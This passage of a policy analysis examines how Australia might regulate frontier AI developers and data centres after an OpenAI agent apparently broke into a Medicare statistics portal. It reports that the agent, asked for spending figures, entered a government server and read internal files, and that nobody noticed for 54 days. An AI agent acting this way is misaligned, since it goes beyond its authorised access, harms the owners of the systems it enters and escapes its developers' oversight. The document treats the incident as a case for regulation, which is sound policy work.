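The company and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic had searched for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none. Their support should make a law easier to pass. It probably also reflects self-interest, since a common rule would bind their competitors and be far less threatening than criminal liability.

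### Should failing to prevent harm be a crime?

Crimes such as hacking normally require a person who intended to do wrong. OpenAI had asked its agent for spending figures, and there is no sign that anyone at the company wanted it to break in. A court cannot convict the agent itself. By November, it was clear that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident.

Recommendation 8 contains two ways to fill this gap, and the government could adopt either or both. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", meaning serious breaches of the new AI rules. The other is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The prosecution would not have to find an employee who intended the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia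 could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the offence as a world first, though it has a precedent in another field. Since 2024, an Australian company has been liable if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

Supporters don't want ignorance to be an excuse. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The developer is best able to prevent harm because it decides what an agent can reach and who monitors it. PM&C notes that the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, and it wants regulation to create equally strong incentives for safety.

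The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that fines have failed because these companies are too rich to be deterred by them. His argument supports prosecuting executives more than it supports the offence PM&C describes, which applies to companies. A court cannot imprison a company, so the usual punishment would be another fine. A conviction might also hurt OpenAI's reputation and its chances of winning government contracts, but Walsh's objection would still largely apply unless executives could also be prosecuted.

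"Reasonable steps" would also be hard to define. PM&C says that the companies developing AI do not yet know the full extent of its risks. Without settled standards, a court would probably look at what other developers do, so a handful of companies could define their own legal duty. Published safety standards would help, but they would need frequent revision. The government would also have to decide who is responsible for harm done with an open-weight model that someone other than the developer has altered.

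The June case shows how uncertain a prosecution could be. OpenAI clearly developed the agent, but its lawyers could dispute whether reading internal files on a statistics server was harmful enough to count. Prosecutors would question whether OpenAI took reasonable steps, asking why an agent without the usual safeguards was working on the open internet and why nobody noticed the break-in for 54 days. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned about poor monitoring of tests months before another of the company's incidents became public. OpenAI could reply that no developer had faced quite this problem before. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

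The offence could also discourage the reports that the government wants. Australia learned about the break-in because OpenAI looked for it and reported it by email, though late. If such a report could start a criminal investigation, a company's lawyers might advise it to search its logs less thoroughly. Recommendations 4 and 8 therefore need to work together to protect companies that report promptly and reserve the heaviest penalties for those that hide what they know.

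That favours starting with criminal penalties for serious breaches of the reporting rules. To convict a company of deliberately hiding an incident, prosecutors would mainly need to establish when it knew and when it told the government, without having to persuade a court about the right way to contain an experimental agent. They would still need the company's internal records, which a developer such as OpenAI may keep in another country.

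## Can Australia bind AI developers based abroad?

Australia can bind a foreign AI developer that does business in the country, but it has few ways to make that developer accept costs that exceed the value of its Australian business. Since 2024, the federal government has proposed mandatory rules for AI, dropped them and then announced different ones. As of early December 2026, none of the new rules was law.

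### Ten guardrails, then none

In September 2024, the industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings such as hiring and medical care. Companies would have had to make someone accountable for compliance, manage risks, protect data, test their systems and keep a human able to intervene. They would also have had to tell people when AI was involved, let them challenge decisions, share information with suppliers and customers, keep records, and prove their compliance through a formal assessment. The duties would have applied to companies that used AI as well as those that built it, so a bank that bought an American model to score loan applicants would have had its own obligations.

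The department offered three ways to do this: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that changed many at once, or write a single AI act. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), a Senate committee recommended a single act that would name large language models as high-risk. Writing for the conservative Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds replied in *Dissenting report* that AI policy should protect security and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers.

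The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, took a similar view in an interim report in August 2025. It recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps, and treating AI-specific law as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The commission reasoned that AI mostly causes familiar harms by new means. If a lender's model rejects women because they are women, discrimination law already applies, and a second law would add costs but no protection. Business groups also worried about having to comply with two sets of rules.

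The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 ruled out a standalone AI statute, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology*. The government would rely on existing laws, and a new AI Safety Institute would advise the regulators who enforce them. The government did not answer the Senate committee until April 2026, when its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

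Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, objected that the government had dropped the guardrails "with almost no explanation". Two and a half years of consultation had found existing laws inadequate. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* singled out the workplace, where software that sets rosters or monitors staff could damage public trust in AI sooner than any frontier model would.

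The case for relying on existing laws is strongest when someone in Australia sells or uses the AI system, because a regulator then has a familiar kind of defendant. It is much weaker when the harm comes from a system nobody in Australia has bought. Months after an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal, it was still unclear whether the breach was illegal under Australian law, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

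### The return to mandatory rules

The government had changed course before it knew about that breach. In a speech on 15 July 2026, Albanese announced the mandatory Australian Standards for AI and a new Office of AI in his own department. The law firm White & Case called this a reversal in its *Australian AI Update* and expected legislation early in 2027. In *From Principles to Power Points*, Clayton Utz, another law firm, interpreted the speech as a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

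On 10 November, Albanese announced six obligations for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them. The obligations cover only a handful of companies, nearly all American, whereas the 2024 guardrails would have covered banks, hospitals and employers across the economy. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm still has to rely on existing laws and any future reforms to privacy and consumer law.

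California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, so Albanese somewhat overstated Australia's position when he called it a "first mover".

Much of the policy exists only as announcements:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten mandatory guardrails | Proposed September 2024, dropped December 2025 |
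| Australian Standards for AI | Announced July 2026, no bill yet |
| Six obligations and a safety regulator | Announced 10 November 2026 as part of the Standards, no bill yet |
| 18 recommendations of the Medicare review | Accepted 10 November 2026, but they create no new duty |
| More than 40 recommendations from a joint parliamentary committee | Published November 2026, with the government to consider |
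| Digital Duty of Care, mainly for online platforms | Drafted, with a bill before parliament in November 2026 |
| Minimum age of 16 for social media | Law, in force since December 2025 |
| Privacy, consumer and discrimination law | Law |

### What the six obligations would require

The government has described the obligations only in outline. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that consultation will come before the details, and that ministers have not given penalty amounts, a date for a bill or an estimate of compliance costs.

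Developers would have to maintain security controls both while they build a model and after they release it. These controls would have to protect the weights from theft and contain the model itself, for instance by limiting which websites an agent can reach during a test.

**Risk management** would make developers responsible for identifying and controlling serious risks. A company would typically list the ways a model could cause grave harm, test for each one, and decide in advance which results should lead it to add safeguards or hold the model back. It is difficult to settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that sets its own limit can comply by writing down what it already does. Britain has not settled this either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put defining harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in British policy.

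Developers would also have to **publish their safety and security frameworks**, the documents that set out those tests and decisions. The large developers already do this, and California requires it. An Australian duty would add little unless it also made it illegal for a company to depart from its own framework.

**Incident notification** would require companies to report misaligned behaviour and security breaches quickly. It matters more to Australia than to the United States because Australian officials have fewer other ways to learn what happens inside an American company.

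The AI Safety Institute would carry out the **independent evaluation** of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). To test a model well, evaluators need more than the chat window that customers see. They may want a version without its safeguards, and they need it early enough for the developer to fix what they find. The government has not said what access they would get or whether a bad result could delay a release. In October, the parliamentary committee had gone further, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report findings and incidents (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). The Australian Computer Society asked how anyone would know that the testers were competent.

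The last obligation is to **comply with updated standards** as the technology changes. If parliament delegates enough power, the regulator could raise a requirement without waiting for a new act. Otherwise rules may become outdated, because several generations of models can appear in the time it takes to pass a law. But companies would be agreeing to rules that nobody has written yet, so they will probably press for consultation periods and limits on what the regulator can add.

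### How Australian law reaches a foreign company

Australia's Parliament can pass a law about conduct in California. Australian courts presume that a statute applies only within Australia unless its wording shows otherwise, so the drafters have to state that it applies overseas and specify what connection to Australia brings a company under it. Privacy and consumer law both cover foreign companies that carry on business in Australia, even without an office there. Valve, an American company that sold computer games online to about two million Australian accounts, argued that Australian consumer law did not govern its refunds. In 2016, the Federal Court disagreed and fined it A$3 million.

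Whether the new law covers a case like the Medicare breach could depend on what triggers its obligations. If they applied only to models on sale in Australia, they would not cover an internal test agent. Albanese has said the standards will apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. On that wording, a company that sells one model in Sydney would have duties for every model it trains, including those it never releases.

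The regulator can question a foreign developer's Australian subsidiary and serve it with legal papers. But the subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, and its staff may work mainly in sales and lobbying and may not have access to training logs. The law would therefore need to place duties on the parent company, and could require it to appoint an Australian representative who is accountable for meeting them.

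Australia's strongest sanction is to close its market to a developer. Most businesses buy AI through large cloud providers, which have too much property in Australia to ignore an order to stop supplying a model. Individuals could get around a ban with a VPN, and a ban would not stop people from using open-weight models they had already downloaded. The government has not said whether the regulator could suspend a model. The British committee lists a "power to stop" among the things Britain lacks.

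Government purchasing avoids the problem of jurisdiction, because a company that signs a contract accepts its terms. Agencies could refuse to buy from a developer that does not allow independent testing. They would have to be willing to do this even if it meant giving up products they already use, such as Microsoft's Copilot.

If a foreign company breaks Australian law, an Australian court can fine it, and the regulator can collect the fine from the company's Australian bank accounts or from money that Australian customers owe it. American courts generally won't enforce another country's fines, so the regulator generally can't collect from assets in the United States. A company that wants to keep trading in Australia will usually pay anyway.

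Courts can also order a company to act, but they are wary of orders that take effect overseas. In April 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, told the social network X to remove video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid the video from users in Australia. The Commissioner wanted it removed worldwide, but a Federal Court judge refused to extend a temporary order, partly because it would have governed what people in other countries could see. The Commissioner then dropped the case. A judge might be more willing to order repairs to an AI agent, since an agent running in California can break into a server in Canberra. Even so, a developer would probably offer a fix that applied only to Australia, as X did.

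### What would a developer choose?

Suppose the regulator orders a developer to change how its agents behave. The figures below are illustrative. The developer makes A$200 million a year in profit from Australia. Changing the model would cost it A$150 million, mostly from delaying a release worldwide. Writing new policies without changing the model would cost A$10 million. If the developer openly ignores the order, it has a 90 per cent chance of a fine. If it only writes new policies, the chance is 30 per cent when the regulator's testing of the model is weak and 90 per cent when it is strong.

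The table gives the developer's expected Australian profit for the year, in millions of dollars, after these costs.

| Situation (illustrative) | Change the model | Change only the paperwork | Ignore the order | Leave Australia | Best for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$110 million fine, weak testing | 50 | 157 | 101 | 0 | Paperwork |
| A$110 million fine, strong testing | 50 | 91 | 101 | 0 | Risk the fine |
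| A$300 million fine, strong testing | 50 | −80 | −70 | 0 | Change the model |
| A$300 million fine, strong testing, and the change costs A$250 million | −50 | −80 | −70 | 0 | Leave |

In the top row, for example, the paperwork option starts with A$200 million. Subtracting A$10 million in costs and A$33 million in expected fines (30 per cent of A$110 million) leaves A$157 million.

A developer based abroad will change its model only if the change costs less than both the fines it expects and the profit it makes in Australia. Parliament can raise the fines, but the size of the Australian market limits their effect. Once the expected fine exceeds the developer's Australian profit, raising it further makes no difference, because the developer would leave the market rather than pay.

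The smaller fine in the example is close to the A$109.2 million maximum proposed for social media companies under the Digital Duty of Care. The security and AI expert Olivia Shen suggested in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) that this might be the benchmark for AI. Shen said a lower figure would look too lenient, while a much higher one could deter investors. European privacy law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue. For a hypothetical developer with A$50 billion in revenue, that is A$2 billion, or ten times the annual Australian profit in the example. The European Union can threaten such a large fine because companies would lose far more by leaving its market.

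Counting only one year of profits makes leaving look more attractive than it is. The developer would pay for the change once but could earn Australian profits for many years, so a company that planned to stay might accept even the A$250 million cost. OpenAI also has plans for a large data centre in Sydney, which would make leaving awkward. But if a developer left, Australian firms and agencies would lose a service they rely on, and the government is counting on AI to raise productivity. A threat to leave might therefore influence ministers even if the company did not want to carry it out.

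A company can also withdraw only some of its services. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news for Australian users for about a week to protest a bill that would make it pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amend the bill. An AI developer could similarly keep selling its chatbot in Australia but withhold its agents.

### Leicht's case against trying

The European Union has a far larger market than Australia, but Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that even the EU can constrain American developers. The EU's AI Act wrote the assumptions of 2023 into law, and the authorities have delayed enforcement several times. Leicht thinks the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models is well drafted, but the EU's power is limited because a developer can ask the US administration to step in once a requirement becomes really burdensome.

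Europe's privacy law influenced companies around the world, but Leicht argues that this would be hard to repeat with AI. Privacy rules spread while mid-level officials were settling the details and few politicians were paying attention. Governments now treat AI as a matter of national power, and the US government watches anyone who regulates its technology companies. Leicht also questions how much the European rules add to California's, and the same question applies to any Australian rules.

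Even a failed attempt would use up some of Australia's limited influence in Washington. Leicht thinks a middle power should use that influence for its own interests, and Australia might want it the next time the United States cuts off foreign access to a model. Australia also has few AI specialists, and any who are writing rules for companies in San Francisco are not protecting hospitals from cyberattacks. Leicht expects criminals to target rich middle powers early, because people there have money and governments are slow to prepare. Australia can build defences against that kind of misuse, and against economic upheaval, without anyone else's permission.

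The United States could plausibly retaliate through trade. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada abandoned the tax within days. Two months later, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. The obligations Australia imposed would fall almost entirely on American companies. The Australian government could answer that a Chinese developer with an equally capable model would have the same duties, but Washington might not accept this.

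The risk depends on the type of rule. Large fines would look most like the tax that provoked the dispute with Canada. Requiring developers to tell a government that an AI agent has entered its server is much harder to present as protectionism, especially when OpenAI and Anthropic both support such a requirement.

Leicht's argument is persuasive against demanding costly changes to how American companies develop their models, but weaker against a reporting duty. Leicht's main complaint is that safety advocates ask middle powers to use their influence on a global mission with only indirect benefits at home. But a reporting duty would directly benefit Australia by alerting it when somebody else's software breaks into its government websites.

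### Can a developer comply in Australia only?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies extend European rules to the rest of the world. The effect depends partly on a market too big for companies to leave, which Australia does not have, and partly on a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in several.

Developers can easily change much of an AI service for a single country. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, then restored it with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. It did not build a separate model for Italy. A developer could likewise put an extra filter on Australian accounts, turn off a feature by location or send a report only to the Australian government.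 If developers can meet most of their obligations this way, Australia will get compliance without much influence over the models.

Changes to a model's weights, by contrast, are hard to limit to one country. The same trained model can serve customers in every country, and Leicht concedes that developing wholly separate AI products for one market is infeasible. If a developer retrains its model so that agents stop breaking into websites, French websites become safer too. Better security around the weights also protects everyone, because a thief can run a stolen copy anywhere.

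Real security controls and risk management would therefore benefit people well beyond Australia. But they are also the obligations most likely to require expensive changes, which a country with a small market has the least power to insist on. Incident notices require little enough of developers that Australia can obtain them, but they would help Kenya only if the Australian government shared them.

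Independent evaluation may offer a way around this. Suppose Australian testers find that a model gives away customers' passwords when an email is worded in a certain way. The developer has good reason to fix the fault for everyone, because it could lose customers in New York as well as Sydney. The testers need access and skill, but the threat of a large fine may not be necessary. This works only for faults that the developer also wants to fix. If the testers object to something profitable, such as an agent that works fast because it rarely stops to ask permission, the developer again faces the choices in the table.

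### Does the social media precedent transfer?

Australia has led other countries on one technology rule, a minimum age of 16 for social media. *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible* (Stark, 2026) compares the AI plan with that policy, and Shen thinks the government is using its approach to social media as a model. Denmark and Malaysia took notice of the age limit and announced their own in November 2025, before the Australian law took effect.

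That timing shows how attractive the idea was, but it is little evidence of whether the policy worked, because no results were available yet. The Australian government tightened its own rules in September 2026, less than a year after they began.

Other governments copied Australia's social media age limit, but platforms applied it to accounts in Australia and did not remove 15-year-olds elsewhere. The precedent is good evidence that other parliaments may borrow an Australian law, but no evidence that companies will extend one voluntarily. If anything, it shows that companies can easily confine a rule to one country.

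An age limit is also unusually easy for other countries to copy. Anyone can understand it, parents in many countries share the worry behind it, and each government can enforce it on accounts within its borders. A government that copied Australia's evaluation duty would need specialists and access to the models, and few governments have both. Incident notification is easier to copy than the evaluation duty because it is simple to explain and useful to any country with government websites.

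The age limit offers some reassurance that companies would not leave Australia over regulation. The big platforms disliked the law, but they stayed and gave up their youngest Australian users. But they did not have to rebuild their products for the rest of the world, which an AI developer might have to do if Australia ordered a change to the model itself.

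## What can Australia ask of those who build data centres there?

A company that wants to build a large data centre in Australia needs land, planning approval and a grid connection, and governments can attach conditions to each. Selling a chatbot to Australians requires no such approval. The federal government has worked out conditions on electricity and water in some detail, but conditions on the safety of the AI inside the data centre are much less developed. By early December 2026, the federal parliament had not passed either kind into law.

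### Before and after the concrete sets

Albanese argued in July that Australia had to set its terms now, because it could not reopen negotiations after companies had built "whatever they want, wherever they want". Economists who study mining have often seen governments do exactly that, a pattern they call the obsolescing bargain. A government offers generous terms to attract a mine, then raises the tax once the company has dug a pit it can't move. Investors know this, so they ask for guarantees before digging starts.

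Like a mine, a data centre's building, substation and cooling plant stay where they are, but the owner can ship the expensive chips and servers abroad, or decline to replace them when they wear out. A model trained there can be transferred out over a fast cable in less than an hour. Albanese's argument is strongest for features that belong in the design, such as a secure wing, a recycled-water pipe or a large battery, because they cost much less to include from the start than to add later.

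The states control most planning approvals and handle them differently. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, New South Wales treats large data centres as state significant development, Victoria often sends major proposals to a minister, and South Australia uses its pathway for essential infrastructure. The federal government assesses some projects under environmental law, and the Treasurer can already attach enforceable conditions to foreign investment approvals.

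Grid connection may be the most effective checkpoint, since a data centre cannot run without power. In *Nine governments, one rulebook*, Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) expect governments to enforce the energy standards by refusing a connection agreement to anyone who does not comply. The company that runs the transmission network in New South Wales has already adopted a similar policy.

New South Wales has also proposed an entry bond of A$30,000 a megawatt to deter speculative applications, and an upgrade fee of A$200,000 a megawatt in the region around Sydney, Newcastle and Wollongong, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth. The developer of a 1,000 MW campus there would post a bond of A$30 million and pay a fee of A$200 million. It would also pay for its reserved capacity, whether or not it used it. These terms should remove some speculative projects from the queue.

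### From expectations to standards

On 23 March 2026, the Australian Government published *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, its first attempt at national terms. The five expectations concern the national interest, energy, water, skills and research. The government expects developers to bring new clean power to the grid, pay their share of the cost of power lines, and use non-potable water where they can. It also expects them to train local workers, prepare for threats, and allow only authorised people physical and digital access. The largest providers of compute are expected to offer it on favourable terms to Australian start-ups, researchers and not-for-profits.

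These expectations are not legally binding, as HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* points out. Federal regulators give priority to the proposals that best meet them, so developers who ignore them wait longer for assessment. Developers whose projects need no federal assessment lose little by ignoring them.

In July, Albanese said that the mandatory Australian Standards for AI would replace this arrangement. Large new data centres would be legally required to underwrite new power supply, which typically means signing a long contract with a planned solar or wind farm so that a bank will lend the money to build it. They would also have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out and pay their full share of connection costs. Albanese added in a media release that they would have to reduce their power use when the grid needed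 it. The same framework would cover AI training.

National Cabinet (2026), the meeting of the Prime Minister with state and territory leaders, considered the plan on 26 August and agreed to develop consistent mandatory standards for energy, water and land use. Developers would have to comply with federal law in addition to obtaining state planning approvals. The Commonwealth said it intended to legislate early in 2027 and to include conditions "associated with delivering AI training", but did not explain what those conditions were.

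The leaders did not agree that the new power had to be renewable. Energy ministers had backed such a rule in July, although Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed it, according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026). Both governments opposed it again in August, and Michael West Media's *PM backs down on renewables mandate for data centres* (2026) described the outcome as a retreat by Albanese. Mansour and colleagues note that both jurisdictions own power stations, and think it is unclear whether the federal government could have overridden them.

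In September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026) invited comments on proposed requirements, with submissions closing on 9 October. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported that the draft would apply to data centres of 30 MW or more. Operators would still have to underwrite enough new renewable generation to offset all their demand, but they could back up that generation with gas as well as batteries or pumped hydro. Queensland and the Northern Territory had asked for more freedom than the draft gave.

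### What a "net generator" has to build

Suppose a company builds a 1,000 MW campus that runs day and night at an average of 80 per cent of its capacity. It draws 800 MW on average, or about 7 TWh a year. A solar farm with a capacity factor of 25 per cent produces a quarter of what it would at full power all year, so the company needs 800 ÷ 0.25 = 3,200 MW, or 3.2 GW, of solar to generate that much over a year. This excludes firming, meaning the batteries, dams or gas plants that supply power when solar farms can't.

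If the campus used only half its connection, as AEMO expects of mature data centres, 2 GW of solar would be enough. The law will therefore have to specify whether it counts the power a data centre uses or the power it has reserved.

The table shows an average day for the 800 MW load and 3.2 GW of solar, with ten hours of useful sunlight.

| | Ten hours of sun | Fourteen hours without | Whole day |
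|---|---|---|---|
| Solar output (GWh) | 19.2 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Campus use (GWh) | 8.0 | 11.2 | 19.2 |
| Balance (GWh) | +11.2 | −11.2 | 0 |

Over the day the campus supplies as much electricity to the grid as it takes from it, so it would comply with an annual rule if every day were like this one. Yet each night it would take 11.2 GWh from other power stations, many of which burn coal or gas. The extra solar power at noon is also worth less than it looks, because on many sunny days the eastern grid already has more solar power than it can use.

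To match its demand hour by hour, the company would have to store those 11.2 GWh, nearly seven times the designed capacity of the Waratah Super Battery north of Sydney. The company would also need a few hundred more megawatts of panels to make up for the energy that batteries lose.

Winter is harder. If the capacity factor falls to 15 per cent for a week, the panels produce about 11.5 GWh a day, which is 7.7 GWh less than the campus uses. A bigger battery would not help, because there is no surplus to charge it. The company has to get the rest from wind, hydroelectricity or gas, or use less power.

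Regulators could choose a rule between the annual and the hourly one. Corrs describe guidelines in New South Wales that mention firming of 25 per cent of generation capacity for four hours. For this campus that would be 800 MW for four hours, enough to last from sunset to late evening, when household demand is highest, but not through the night.

The proposed duty to cut load in an emergency would suit a training campus better than most data centres, because a training run, unlike a hospital's records system, can save its progress and stop for an evening. Idle chips would still lose value, however. Sudden cuts can also endanger the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia prompted about 60 data centres to switch to backup supply almost at once, and the grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of demand. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules for the eastern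 grid, has drafted technical standards because large data centres could otherwise make the grid less stable. It sought comments on the draft until May (AEMC, 2026).

### Conditions on what happens inside

Energy and water rules protect household bills and rivers, and they may keep voters willing to accept data centres, but safety needs its own conditions. A data centre that meets every energy rule could still be used to train a model that helps criminals hack into hospitals. The September consultation paper separates requirements for large data centres from conditions for AI training. Under the proposals, as International Business Times describes them, companies that trained models in Australia would have to meet safety and security baselines and report defined incidents.

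A company that trains its models in Texas and only runs them in Sydney would escape the conditions on training. It would still be subject to any obligations parliament places on frontier developers in general.

The most ambitious safety condition is early access to models. In October a parliamentary committee recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models in return for permission to train in Australia, Xinhua reported. The agencies could then search Australian systems for weaknesses and warn the owners, much as the first recipients of Anthropic's Mythos Preview could search their own systems. How much this helps depends on how early the access comes. A week before release is enough time to write a warning but not to repair a hospital's computers. Developers also use models internally before they sell them, as the Medicare breach showed. A stronger condition would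 require access from the first time a company lets a new model act outside a sealed test environment. It would also have to cover models the company trains elsewhere, because otherwise a developer could train a modest model in Australia and withhold its best one from the agencies.

Another condition would protect model weights from theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Guards, vetted staff and locked racks help prevent physical theft. To slow theft over the network, the operator could cap outgoing traffic, since a site that only trains models has little reason to send out much data. At 10 megabits a second, copying two terabytes would take more than 18 days, which gives somebody a chance to notice. The cap would be a nuisance for a company that spreads one training run over several sites.

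Australia's critical infrastructure law covers data centres mainly because governments and essential services store data in them. A campus that trained models for a single American company might therefore fall outside it. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group, proposed to a separate Senate inquiry that the law be extended to large AI compute, and called for a moratorium on approvals for the very largest sites. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) describes the inquiry.

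A government could also require notice of large training runs, so that its testers know a powerful model is coming. In October 2023 the United States ordered developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That threshold would be far too low for the campus in the example. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 800 MW runs 400,000 chips. At a thousand trillion operations a second each, they would reach 10^26 in about three days. Officials would soon stop reading notices that arrived twice a week. The government would do better to ask for notice whenever a developer starts training a model it expects to be more capable than its last.

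Customer checks would work like the rules that make banks identify their clients. Before renting out thousands of chips, a cloud company would have to establish who the customer was and whether it was acting for someone else, such as a criminal group or a state under sanctions. The cloud company has to do the checking, because the owner of the building may have Microsoft as its only tenant and not know who Microsoft's customers are. A buyer could still avoid the checks by splitting its order among several providers.

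Finally, governments can ask for compute. Reserved capacity would be more reliable than the favourable terms mentioned in the March expectations, because a discount is no use when other customers have taken every chip. One per cent of the example campus would be 4,000 chips, which universities could use to test large open-weight models. Banks and agencies could run their fallback models there too, provided an American company could not cut off their access.

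| Condition | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clean power, water saving, limits on access to buildings and systems, favourable terms for local researchers | Adopted in March as expectations, not binding |
| Duties to offset energy use, pay connection costs and cut load | Proposed for legislation in 2027 |
| A requirement that the new power be renewable | In the September draft, contested by two governments |
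| Safety baselines and incident reports for companies that train in Australia | Proposed in September |
| Early model access for security agencies | Recommended by the joint committee in October |
| Compute reserved for domestic use | Recommended by the joint committee in November |
| Critical infrastructure law for large AI compute | Proposed by a civil society group in June |
| Notice of large training runs, customer checks | Policy options, absent from the March expectations |

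### The joint committee and its dissenter

The October letter came from the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which parliament created in August. The opposition proposed the committee and the government agreed, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October, before finishing its inquiry, because it thought the Medicare breach showed the need for stronger safeguards. Along with early access to models, it asked for an immediate review of how the government protects the data it holds, and a permanent parliamentary inquiry that could examine new regulation quickly.

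The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government had been accused of vetting the letter and that one senator was worried about interference. If the accusation is true, the letter may be milder than some members wanted.

Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee, in its final report in November, supported both data centres and frontier training in Australia. In return, the committee wanted national standards for energy and water, reserved compute, and conditions on companies that train advanced models.

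Senator David Pocock, an independent, rejected this bargain in a 69-page dissent. In *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, he complains of "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'" and accuses both major parties of putting foreign AI companies first. He wants a pause on all data centre approvals until strict rules are in place, a ban on gas as a primary power source, and a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue. He would also apply the new rules to data centres that are running or under construction, so he evidently does not share Albanese's view that Australia gets only one chance.

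The levy would be hard to collect from the campuses that matter most for safety. A data centre that trains models for its owner has no outside customers, so its revenue on paper is whatever the parent company decides to pay it. A charge per megawatt would be harder to avoid.

Pocock's other main target is copyright, where the government has something developers want. Australia has no general fair use defence and no exception for text and data mining, so a company that trains a large model there can't be sure it can legally copy the material it needs, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Anthropic's envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, told the joint committee that licensing every piece of content was "technically impossible". Neely (2026) replied in *Technically impossible* that this may be true of a frontier model but not of narrower ones, and that an exception would transfer value from Australian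 creators to mostly foreign developers. Albanese has promised that artists will keep control of their work.

The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes that companies could buy a permit to train AI in Australia if they let creators opt out, met the data centre expectations and accepted other conditions in the national interest. The permit would protect them from copyright claims and help them get power quickly. Safety conditions would fit well in such a permit, because a company that broke them could lose its legal protection, which might deter it more than a fine. But Japan and Singapore already have copyright exceptions that cover much AI training, so the permit would mostly help Australia catch up with them.

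### Is hosting frontier training worth it?

The federal government wants data centre investment. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* gives the new office two tasks, designing the standards and helping to "unlock AI training in Australia". The people who draft the safety conditions are therefore also trying to attract the companies those conditions would bind. In August, Albanese told business leaders that he wanted large training data centres, provided they kept public support (MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026)). *Getting it right* says "we cannot afford to forgo data centre investment". A company that has read it will doubt that the government would ever refuse a project.

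There is still a reasonable case for hosting. Australian inspectors can enter a building in New South Wales, and an Australian court can enforce an order against its owner, which avoids many of the difficulties of regulating a company in California. A developer that has spent billions on a campus and hopes to expand it has good reason to respond to officials. Hosting might also help Australia negotiate access to the models.

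Australia's influence is narrower than this suggests, because the company can copy the weights to the United States when a training run ends and delete them in Australia. If the government then threatened to close the campus, the company would risk losing capacity for its next model but would keep the one it had already trained. Australia can therefore insist on how a company behaves at the campus, but has a much weaker claim on what it does with the model afterwards.

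Critics of hosting worry that more data centres will speed up AI development and leave less time for safety research to catch up. Hosting hardly changes the pace if a company would otherwise have built the same campus in Canada, but it does speed up development if power is so short elsewhere that the campus would not exist without Australia. Australia also has the most leverage in the second case, because the company has nowhere else to go. The government therefore can't consistently argue both that its power and land are scarce enough to extract serious concessions and that the training would have happened anyway.

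A frontier campus would also attract spies and, in a war, possibly missiles. Australia already accepts this kind of risk at Pine Gap, but it gets intelligence in return. The most valuable thing at a training campus is the model weights, and their theft would harm other countries as well as Australia. The government should therefore make strong security for the weights a precondition of hosting, and not trade it away for more jobs.

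The fear that strict terms will drive builders away is partly justified, and Albanese shares it. He said in July that trying to legislate for every possible risk could mean "missing out on investment altogether". But the conditions differ greatly in cost. At an illustrative A$1.5 million a megawatt, 3.2 GW of solar costs A$4.8 billion, and storage could add billions more, although the company would have to buy electricity anyway. A secure room for government testers, a cap on outgoing data and a duty to report incidents would cost a tiny fraction of that. A company willing to pay for the solar farm would probably not leave because it also had to provide a room for testers.

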